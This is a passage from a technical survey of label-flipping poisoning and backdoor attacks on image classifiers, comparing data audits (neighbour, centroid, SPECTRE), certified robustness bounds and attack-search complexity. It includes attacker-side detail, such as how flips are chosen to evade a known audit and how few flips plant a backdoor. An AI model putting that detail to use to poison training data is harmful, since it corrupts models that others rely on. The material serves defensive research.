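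To test whether training on labels was itself the problem, Dey and Islam trained the same kind of network, in the same way, on the correct labels. Its features gave an AUROC of 0.995, so label-trained features suit this task very well when the training labels don't include the flips. A real defender could not use that network, since anyone with the correct labels would not need an audit.

Even with an AUROC of 0.967, an average flipped image ranks below 3.3 per cent of the 48,500 correctly labelled ones. That is 1,600 images, more than the attacker flipped in total. A defender can delete only the top of the ranking, so the AUPRC is a more useful measure. It is roughly the average precision as the defender works down the ranking, and guessing would score 0.03 here.

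The next table gives the AUPRC for the neighbour check and for a centroid check, which compares each image with the average features of every class.

| Source of the features | Trucks as deer: neighbour | Trucks as deer: centroid | Dogs as cats: neighbour | Dogs as cats: centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Frozen DINOv2, small version | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
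| Frozen DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space, not the filter, decides the result. The first row supports this, since neither check works on the poisoned features. The second row fits such a strong claim less well, because switching from neighbours to centroids on the small DINOv2's features doubled the score for dogs and cats.

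### Why class averages did better

The centroid check measures how similar image $i$ is to the average features of the images labelled $c$, for every class $c$. If $s_{ic}$ is that similarity, the image's suspicion score is

$$\text{suspicion}(i)=\max_c s_{ic}-s_{i\tilde y_i}$$

where the last term is the similarity to the class the image is labelled with. The score is zero if the image resembles its own class most, and rises as another class fits better. The version in the table is trimmed: it drops the 20 per cent of each class farthest from a first average, then computes the average again.

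Flipped labels shift these averages too, but not enough to hide the flips. If 23 per cent of the images labelled "cat" are typical dogs, the "cat" average moves about 23 per cent of the way towards the dogs. The "dog" average barely moves, because nearly everything still labelled "dog" is a dog. A relabelled dog is still closer to the "dog" average, though by a margin roughly 23 per cent smaller than before. A neighbour check, by contrast, can miss a relabelled dog when many of the dogs near it are also labelled "cat".

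The same reasoning suggests that class averages could catch the cluster attack. If an attacker relabels 31 of 60 crossed sevens as ones, a neighbour vote can no longer identify the right label, but the class average over thousands of sevens hardly moves. The relabelled images would stand out as long as crossed sevens look more like other sevens than like ones. If they looked more like ones, the check would flag the 29 correct labels instead. Dey and Islam tested only backdoors, so this remains a prediction.

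They also ranked examples by the poisoned network's own loss, the option that needs the least computation. On dogs and cats this gave an AUROC of 0.757, better than the neighbour check on the same network's features. But catching 90 per cent of the flips this way meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half the dataset.

### What happened after retraining

A defender wants a safe model more than a good ranking, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspected images and retrained the network. For the truck-to-deer attack, deleting 2,981 images flagged by the centroid check reduced the success rate from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.5 to 92.2 per cent, close to the 92.6 per cent of a network trained on correct labels.

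The other three attacks still succeeded about 24 or 25 per cent of the time, down from between 94 and 99 per cent. Some of the remaining successes for dogs and cats are ordinary errors, because a network trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1 per cent of dogs with the trigger as cats.

The number of images to delete came from the neighbour check, which flags an image when more than half its neighbours have a different label. The centroid check had no good cut-off of its own. With the same cut-off of one half, the untrimmed version flagged only 61 images in the truck-to-deer attack. A defender who copied this procedure would therefore need to run both checks.

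### The comparison with SPECTRE

SPECTRE, the strongest published defence against FLIP, uses the poisoned network's features. It builds on *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which found that backdoored examples tend to leave a trace in the covariance of those features (how they vary together). SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean examples, rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, and looks for examples that still increase the variance in one direction.

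The estimate must be robust, meaning that the poison barely affects it. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that with an ordinary estimate, rescaling evens out the poison's direction along with all the others, which leaves nothing unusual to detect.

Jha and colleagues reported that SPECTRE cut FLIP's success rate to 1.7 per cent when the attack used the wave pattern and 1,500 flips, while two simpler filters left it at about 80 per cent or more. Dey and Islam got a similar result, 0.97 per cent, but SPECTRE had to delete 20 per cent of every class, 10,000 images in total. Accuracy on ordinary images was 90.9 per cent, 1.3 points lower than with the centroid check. On dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images.

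In the headline comparison, SPECTRE removed 8,555 correctly labelled images to catch at least 90 per cent of the flips in the truck-to-deer attack, while the centroid check removed only 69, a difference of a factor of 124. But stopping at exactly that point requires knowing which labels are false. The audit that Dey and Islam actually ran deleted 2,981 images, of which at most 1,500 could have been flips, so it lost at least 1,481 correctly labelled ones. SPECTRE lost nearly six times that minimum, which is still a large difference.

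SPECTRE also improves greatly if the user specifies which class contains the poison. On dogs and cats, it then found 82.8 per cent of the flips and lost 1,739 good images, while the centroid check found 90 per cent and lost 2,082. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies a different backdoor, found that SPECTRE detected the poison well in some cases but could not separate it from clean data in others.

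Frozen features do not help every filter. Activation clustering, a relative of SPECTRE, splits each class into two groups without comparing labels and treats one group as suspect. Within the class labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, where it ranked the flips as less suspicious than real cats. It could detect the flips on the poisoned features because the poisoned network had learned the trigger, which DINOv2 had not. The evidence therefore supports frozen features only for filters that test whether a label fits its image.

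Frozen features also take less compute. Running the small DINOv2 once over the dataset added about 8 per cent to the compute used to train the final model. SPECTRE requires fully training a network on the poisoned data first, which doubles the compute.

### When a better score leaves a worse model

Dey and Islam also used each of five checks, all based on DINOv2's features, to delete 2,728 images from the dog-to-cat data. One was Confident Learning, a widely used method that looks for examples where a model confidently predicts a class other than the recorded one.

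| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Centroid | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Centroid, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

The two neighbour checks had the highest AUROC, yet they left the attack more than twice as successful as the centroid checks did. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, which is mostly correct labels that no defender would delete. AUPRC predicted the attack's success better, though not perfectly.

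Dey and Islam also treat smaller reversals as meaningful, such as the trimmed centroid check scoring higher than the plain one but leaving a slightly worse model. Those gaps are about 3 points, and repeated runs of the trimmed version varied by about 2.5, so they could be chance. The result for Confident Learning is too large to be chance.

Part of the reason may be that a backdoor needs few flips. When Jha and colleagues varied the number in their truck-to-deer attack, 150 flips gave a success rate of 12.4 per cent, 300 gave 54.9 and 500 gave 87.2. If an audit catches 1,000 of 1,500 flips, the remaining 500 could be enough for a strong attack. The comparison is rough, because the 500 flips in the experiment were the attacker's first choices, and those an audit misses may be weaker. Even so, catching two-thirds of the flips may help much less than it seems, and catching 90 per cent instead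 of 80 could matter a great deal, since it would leave 150 flips instead of 300.

### Counting flips that would look normal

To find out why the audit stopped one attack and only weakened the other three, Dey and Islam measured how much the classes overlap. For each pair, they counted the images in the first class that could take the second class's label and still match the labels of at least half of their 20 neighbours. They found 265 such images among the 5,000 dogs relabelled as cats, 82 for cats as dogs, 72 for cars as trucks and none for trucks as deer.

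The audit removed the attack on the one pair with a count of zero. On the other three pairs, which had counts of 72, 82 and 265, the final success rates were 24.6, 24.4 and 24.3 per cent, so the size of the count made almost no difference. The split between zero and non-zero counts rests on that single pair, although 29 of the 90 possible pairs in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero. A defender also could not compute the count in advance, because it requires correct labels.

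The count covers each flip in isolation, but flips in the same region can make one another harder to detect. Suppose a dog's 20 neighbours are 8 cats and 12 dogs. If an attacker relabels only that dog as a cat, 12 neighbours disagree and the check flags it. If the attacker also relabels three of the neighbouring dogs as cats, only 9 disagree, and the first dog passes because most of its neighbours are now labelled cats.

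Dey and Islam acknowledge the shielding but say that a count of zero stays zero. That holds only for isolated flips. If 21 trucks each have the other 20 as their nearest neighbours, relabelling one as a deer leaves it with 20 disagreeing neighbours, but relabelling all 21 as deer leaves none of them with any. An attacker might not be able to plant a backdoor with such flips, but a zero count does not prove that the neighbour check will catch an attack on a cluster.

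### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's features and scoring code, so that it could choose only flips that would score as unsuspicious. In the dog-to-cat attack, the centroid check found 1.4 per cent of the flips chosen to evade it, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5 per cent of the same flips. The neighbour check is also harder to evade, because few dogs have cats as near neighbours in the feature space.

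They conclude that the best check against an unaware attacker is the first to fail against an informed one. That is true of detection, but evading the centroid check gained the attacker almost nothing once the models were retrained, because the flips that looked normal were also much weaker at planting the backdoor. When the defender used the check to delete 5 per cent of the data, the attack succeeded 24.2 per cent of the time if the attacker evaded the check and 24.3 per cent if the attacker ignored it.

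Switching checks did not help the defender much either. When the flips were chosen to evade the centroid check, switching to the neighbour check gave 22.2 per cent, but with only three runs the difference from the centroid check could be due to chance. When the flips were chosen to evade the neighbour check, switching to the centroid check was slightly worse, at 15.8 per cent instead of 13.8. A stronger attacker could also redesign the whole attack to evade the audit.

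### Would it work on other images?

The evidence covers one dataset, one network architecture, one budget and one working trigger. Dey and Islam also tried a small patch in one corner as a trigger, but drew no conclusions from it. The undefended attack reached only 32.4 per cent with that patch, compared with a published 99.9 per cent for a version with patches in all four corners.

The more serious limit is that DINOv2's features already separate the kinds of object in CIFAR-10 well. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using those features gets 96.3 per cent of the images right. Medical scans or satellite pictures may not form such clean groups, and Dey and Islam did not test either.

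The nearest medical evidence is discouraging. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers check 16,577 photographs of skin conditions and identified about 32 per cent of the labels as errors. Of the several methods they tested for finding those errors, the best was SelfClean (described in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2023), which learns features from the dataset's own images without labels, then compares each image's distance from its own class with its distance from other classes. Its AUROC was only 0.583, while Confident Learning scored 0.481, slightly worse than guessing.

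SelfClean learned its features without labels and from the right kind of image, so neither flipped labels affecting training nor an unfamiliar domain explains the low score. The dataset has 114 diagnoses, some of them hard to tell apart, and the crowd workers also often disagreed about which labels were wrong. Ordinary mistakes also tend to fall on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10N, which compares CIFAR-10's labels with new human annotations, SelfClean reached only 0.611. A truck labelled as a deer is far easier to spot, so success against FLIP is weak evidence of how well an audit finds ordinary mistakes.

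*An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher, 2026) tests three methods for finding false labels in satellite image data where between 10 and 70 per cent of the labels had been made false. One of them, TopoFilter, links neighbouring examples in the feature space of the network being trained, so the false labels affect the features it uses. It still found many of them, presumably because random errors do not pull the features in one consistent direction and because it starts filtering early in training. All three methods did worse when examples from each class were mislabelled as only a few other classes. At the highest noise levels, cleaning the data sometimes did not reduce the share of false labels.

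*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on medical images. Its method takes features from inside an image classifier, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, and flags images that fit another class better than the class they are labelled with. Like the centroid check, it compares each image with whole classes. In one example, correcting the data and training the network further reduced test errors by 33.8 per cent.

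None of these studies tests a frozen public network against deliberate flips in medical or satellite data, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage seen on CIFAR-10 holds there. A filter can also use the meaning of the label as well as the image. *LEMoN* (2024) places images and text in a shared feature space, measures how far each image lies from its own label or caption, and adds evidence from the neighbours of both, giving less weight to neighbours that look mislabelled. If the shared space represents the classes well, the distance between a photo of a dog and the word "cat" stays large however many nearby dog photos an attacker has relabelled.

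## What can be guaranteed against a given number of flips?

A certificate is a proof that a model's answer to one input stays the same no matter which labels an attacker flips, up to a stated number. Researchers can compute certificates for nearest-neighbour votes, for groups of models trained on separate parts of the data, and for idealised neural networks. For a typical image in the standard test sets, the best recent certificates protect against flips to less than 1 per cent of the training labels. An attacker who can flip more labels than that may be able to change the model's answers for a whole cluster.

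*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines a prediction's certified radius as the largest number of flips it can withstand, whichever labels are flipped. A certificate is exact if it proves this number, but it may prove a smaller one. Certified accuracy at $r$ flips is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any $r$ flips.

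A good test result is weaker evidence than a certificate, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. With two classes and 1,000 training labels, a certificate for 50 flips covers all of the roughly $10^{85}$ ways to choose them. But the certificate does not show that the prediction is right, since a model that labels every image "7" regardless of its training data has an unlimited radius.

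Defenders can use a certificate computed on the labels they received, even if some of those labels are already false. If the attacker flipped at most 19 labels, the clean labels differ from the received ones in at most 19 places. A prediction with a radius of 19 on the received labels would therefore have been the same after training on the clean labels. The defender needs an upper limit on the number of false labels, but does not need to know which ones they are.

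### The simplest certificate

Suppose a classifier gives each input the most common label among its 51 nearest training examples, and for one input the vote is 45 sevens to 6 ones. Flipping labels does not move any examples, so the same 51 vote after the attack. Changing a 7 to a 1 moves one vote to the other side, which reduces the margin of 39 by two. After 19 flips the vote is 26 to 25, and the twentieth makes it 25 to 26. No other kind of flip reduces the margin faster, so no set of 19 flips can change the prediction, and the radius is exactly 19.

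In general, if the leading label has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the prediction withstands any

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips, even if ties go to the attacker. The calculation takes almost no time, but the guarantee is limited by the size of the vote. A unanimous vote among 51 neighbours withstands only 25 flips. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with ten equal classes, a vote could include at most 1,000 correct labels and would then withstand at most 499 flips. No nearest-neighbour vote on that dataset could therefore have a certificate for 500 flips, which is a budget of 5 per cent.

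### From one prediction to a whole cluster

Only nearby labels count in such a vote, so the 20 flips that overturn it could be 0.2 per cent of the labels in a dataset of 10,000. If other inputs in the cluster have the same 51 neighbours, those 20 flips change the prediction for all of them.

Certificates for single predictions protect a cluster if the budget is small enough. If every input in the cluster has a radius of at least 19 and the attacker flips at most 19 labels, no prediction changes, because each certificate covers every possible set of 19 flips. At 20 flips, all the guarantees may fail at once.

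Certified accuracy can also make an attack look worse than it is. It assumes the worst flips against each input separately, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all inputs. Certified accuracy at 20 flips could be zero even if no single set of 20 flips would damage more than one cluster.

A joint certificate limits how many predictions one set of flips can change. For nearest-neighbour votes, we can derive a simple one by counting. Suppose every test input has a radius of at least $r$, and no training example is among the neighbours of more than $D$ test inputs. To change $M$ predictions, the attacker needs at least $r+1$ flipped labels in each of $M$ neighbourhoods, and each flip counts in at most $D$ of them. With a budget of $B$ flips,

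$$(r+1)\,M\le D\,B\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad M\le\frac{D\,B}{r+1}$$

If $r$ is 19, $D$ is 60 and the attacker has 100 flips, at most 300 predictions can change. On a test set of 1,000, at least 700 would stay the same, although the individual certificates guarantee none of them against 100 flips. But the 300 could include every crossed seven in the test set, so a joint certificate of this kind protects overall accuracy much better than it protects a small group.

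According to *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023), Jia and colleagues (2022) provide individual and joint certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers, covering both data poisoning and backdoors.

### Averaging over random flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) obtain a certificate through randomised smoothing, which takes the answer that would be most common if a classifier were trained many times, each time with every label flipped independently with probability $q$. A few deliberate flips make little difference to labels that are already this noisy.

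With two classes, the noisy version of an untouched label is wrong with probability $q$, and the noisy version of an attacked label is wrong with probability $1-q$. A standard measure of the difference between two random sources, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, puts the effect of $r$ attacked labels at $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the classifier gives the wrong answer with probability $p$ before the attack, raising that probability to one half takes a divergence of at least $-\tfrac12\ln(4p(1-p))$. The prediction is therefore safe while

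$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

which is the bound that Mohgaonkar and colleagues give for the method. If $p$ is 0.01, then flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random gives a certificate for 19 flips, and flipping 10 per cent gives no certificate at all. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifier less reliable, which raises $p$.

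Retraining a model often enough to measure a very small $p$ would take a lot of computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, then limits $p$ without retraining. This method does not extend to ordinary neural networks.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2021) divide the training data into parts that don't overlap and train one model on each. The models then vote on every input. The method divides the examples without using their labels, so flipping labels cannot change the division. It can also learn features from all the images, as long as it doesn't use their labels to do so.

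Each flip changes the training data of only one model, so it changes at most one vote. The certificate is the same as for nearest neighbours, with models in place of neighbours. If 1,000 models vote 700 to 100, no 299 flips can change the result. This works with any kind of model, including neural networks, because the proof doesn't depend on how a model's predictions change with its training data.

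This defence requires training all those models, each on very little data. Splitting the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves 50 labels per model. The problem is worst for small clusters. If a set of digits split into 1,000 parts contains 80 crossed sevens, at least 920 of the models never train on one and have to classify them by their resemblance to other digits. An attacker who flips 41 of the 80 changes at most 41 votes out of 1,000, so the attack achieves little, but the ensemble may get crossed sevens wrong without any attack.

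The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one flip is enough to change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use the number of flips needed to change each model's vote. Suppose 11 models vote 9 to 2. The attacker has to change four votes, so the ordinary certificate covers three flips. If changing the four easiest votes takes 5, 8, 12 and 15 flips, the attacker needs 40 in total and their certificate covers 39.

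With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the leading class to a third class. This narrows the gap by one vote instead of two but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips is a knapsack problem, much like choosing which clusters to attack, and dynamic programming solves it quickly.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

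To use this method, a defender must know how many flips it takes to change each model. For neural networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate this with the neural tangent kernel $Q_{it}$, which measures how strongly training on example $i$ affects the network's output for input $t$. Training an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss is equivalent to training a support vector machine that uses this kernel to measure similarity.

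Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) used the same equivalence to produce the first exact certificate for neural networks against label flips. Their calculation is NP-hard and in practice handles only a few hundred training examples. It is difficult because a support vector machine gives each example a weight between 0 and a limit $C$, and flipping labels changes the weights too.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove the difficulty by making $C$ very small. Raising any weight then never worsens the quantity that training minimises, so every weight rises to $C$ whatever the labels are. With labels written as $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction is

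$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,Q_{it}\Big)$$

This is a weighted version of the vote of 45 to 6. Suppose seven training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the winning side, a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the 5 reduces the total to 2, and also flipping the 4 reduces it to −6, which changes the prediction. No single flip is enough, so the radius is 1. Flipping labels from the largest contribution down always finds the smallest successful attack, so the certificate is exact, and computing it takes little more work than sorting the contributions.

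With several classes, the calculation finds how many flips each rival class needs to overtake the leader and takes the smallest number. It can ignore cases where a third class overtakes both the leader and the rival, because the third class would then have needed no more flips than the rival.

The guarantee is exact only for a network of infinite width. For a real network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, the difference in output from the infinite-width network shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, but the constant is unknown, so this does not certify any particular network. The tests also used simple networks. On CIFAR-10, they had one hidden layer and no non-linear step, and their inputs were features that a separate network had learned without labels.

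A network with no non-linear step can only compute a linear function. With $C$ this small, it in effect compares each input with the combined features of each class, much as Dey and Islam's centroid check does. Thousands of labels therefore contribute to every prediction, which helps to explain the network's robustness. A cluster also has little influence over its own label, so the network would probably misclassify a cluster that looks more like another class.

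### How many flips the certificates cover

The next table gives results for ensembles of very wide networks trained with a regression loss and strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits individual labels. The median is over the test images that the ensemble classifies correctly, so certified accuracy at the median number of flips is half the ordinary accuracy.

| Data | Models in the ensemble | Labels per model | Median flips certified | Share of all training labels |
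|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 219 | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 173 | 0.35% |
| MNIST | 12 | 5,000 | 356 | 0.59% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 82 | 0.14% |

Small ensembles did better here than large ones, which had seemed necessary for strong certificates. This result depends on the regularisation. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues made it very weak on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change even a model trained on thousands of labels, and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of models. The table also uses the same regularisation for both ensemble sizes on each dataset, and a setting that suits models trained on 5,000 labels may not suit those trained on 50.

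Using a single network instead of an ensemble worked better still. On CIFAR-10, a very wide network trained as a support vector machine with a small $C$ had some certified accuracy at close to 1,000 flips, or 2 per cent of the labels, while Levine and Feizi could not certify any test image beyond 500. On the digits 1 and 7, a single network trained with the regression loss had nearly 80 per cent certified accuracy at a number of flips where the best ensemble had none.

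Splitting the data therefore seems to sacrifice robustness when the defender can certify the model directly. There is not yet a good way to do that for ordinary deep networks. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) track the range of parameters that training could reach under attack, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that this range soon becomes too wide to prove anything, especially with many classes. Voting among separate models remains more practical for these networks. The improved ensemble certificates took about 5 seconds to 2 minutes per CIFAR-10 image.

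All these figures are lower than the budgets in the attack tests. Five per cent of CIFAR-10's labels is 2,500 flips, and the backdoor that Dey and Islam studied used 1,500. Attacks on single groups need fewer flips. Scaled up to the full dataset, the worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups in the subpopulation tests would need on average about 122 flips for a flipped majority with the small network and 182 with the large one. Both numbers are below the median radius of 219, but this does not guarantee that those groups are protected. Half of the correctly classified images have a radius no higher than the median, and the members of a vulnerable group could all be among them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report radii only for whole test sets.

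### When a local learner cannot be safe

Jagielski and colleagues prove that a family of learners is vulnerable to attacks on small groups. They assume that the data consist of $k$ separate groups, that the learner can identify the group of every input, and that there are two possible labels. The learner gives every member of a group the label most common among that group's training examples. Its decisions are local because it uses no information from other groups.

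Under these assumptions, an attacker can change the classifier by adding at most $n/k$ mislabelled examples to a training set of $n$. If $k$ groups share the $n$ examples, the smallest group has at most $n/k$. The attacker copies every example in that group with the opposite label. The group then contains equal numbers of each label, and a learner that uses no other information cannot determine which labels are genuine. Because this only produces a tie, the attacker needs one more example to give the wrong label a majority. An attacker who flips existing labels needs to flip only just over half of those in the group.

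The attacker often needs far fewer than $n/k$ added examples. If the rarest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, fewer than $2\alpha n$ are usually enough. Jagielski and colleagues give an example with 1,000 training examples in five groups, the rarest of which has a share of 1 per cent. The $n/k$ bound is 200 added examples, but 20 are enough with a probability of more than 99 per cent.

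This is consistent with the certificates. A group with 45 true labels and 6 false ones is safe from any 19 flips, and the theorem concerns attackers who can flip more labels. The theorem shows that no local learner can withstand every attack of size $n/k$, but a local learner can still withstand smaller ones.

Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the assumptions hold for nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models (which describe the data as a blend of several groups) and linear models with more parameters than training examples. That they hold for neural networks in general is a conjecture, and the paper's own experiments give some evidence against it. The experiments tested TRIM, a defence that repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss and retrains, and gave it the exact number of false examples. In one group of face photographs, with two false labels for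 each true one, TRIM reduced the damage from 48 percentage points to about zero. A learner that used only the labels in that group could not have recovered, so the network was probably also using what it had learned from other faces. In another group, the damage was 26 points with TRIM, slightly higher than without it.

A learner can avoid the theorem's limit by using information beyond the group's own labels. It can compare the group with the rest of its class, but this works only if the group resembles that class. Trusted labels, which Jagielski and colleagues suggest, are more dependable. If all members of a group belong to the same class, one trusted example from the group is enough to identify that class. A random sample of about 300 trusted examples has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data. For a group that makes up 0.2 per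 cent, the same chance requires about 1,500.

### How hard is it to find the worst flips?

Ihara Centurion and colleagues study what an attacker can do, rather than certifying what an attacker cannot do, with the slow but provably good attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers described earlier. They suggest using such nearly optimal attacks to compare how robust different algorithms are.

Their method randomly divides the feature space into cells, which are smaller where the data are denser. Close neighbours usually fall into the same cell, so most votes depend only on labels within one cell, and the algorithm can treat each cell as a separate small problem.

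The guarantee of coming within $\varepsilon n$ errors of the best attack is weak for small clusters. With 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that margin is 100 errors. If the best attack uses 51 flips to misclassify a cluster of 100, the algorithm could find no attack and still satisfy the guarantee.

*Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* proves that finding the best way to insert new examples is NP-hard. This gives little assurance against label flipping, because the difficulty lies in choosing where to put the new examples, and a label flipper doesn't add any. If only the closest neighbour counts, each prediction depends on exactly one label. The best possible attack is then to rank the training examples by how many correct predictions depend on each one and flip the labels at the top of the list. With more neighbours, the flips interact and the problem becomes harder.

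Even where the best attack is hard to find, a good one may not be. The same paper shows that inserting examples greedily, one location at a time, achieves at least a fraction

$$\frac{1-1/e}{\lceil k/2\rceil}$$

of the best possible score, provided that each step finds the best single location. That is 63 per cent when one neighbour counts and 21 per cent when five do. The difficulty also affects the defender, since an exact joint certificate requires the largest number of predictions that any set of flips could change, which is the attacker's own problem.
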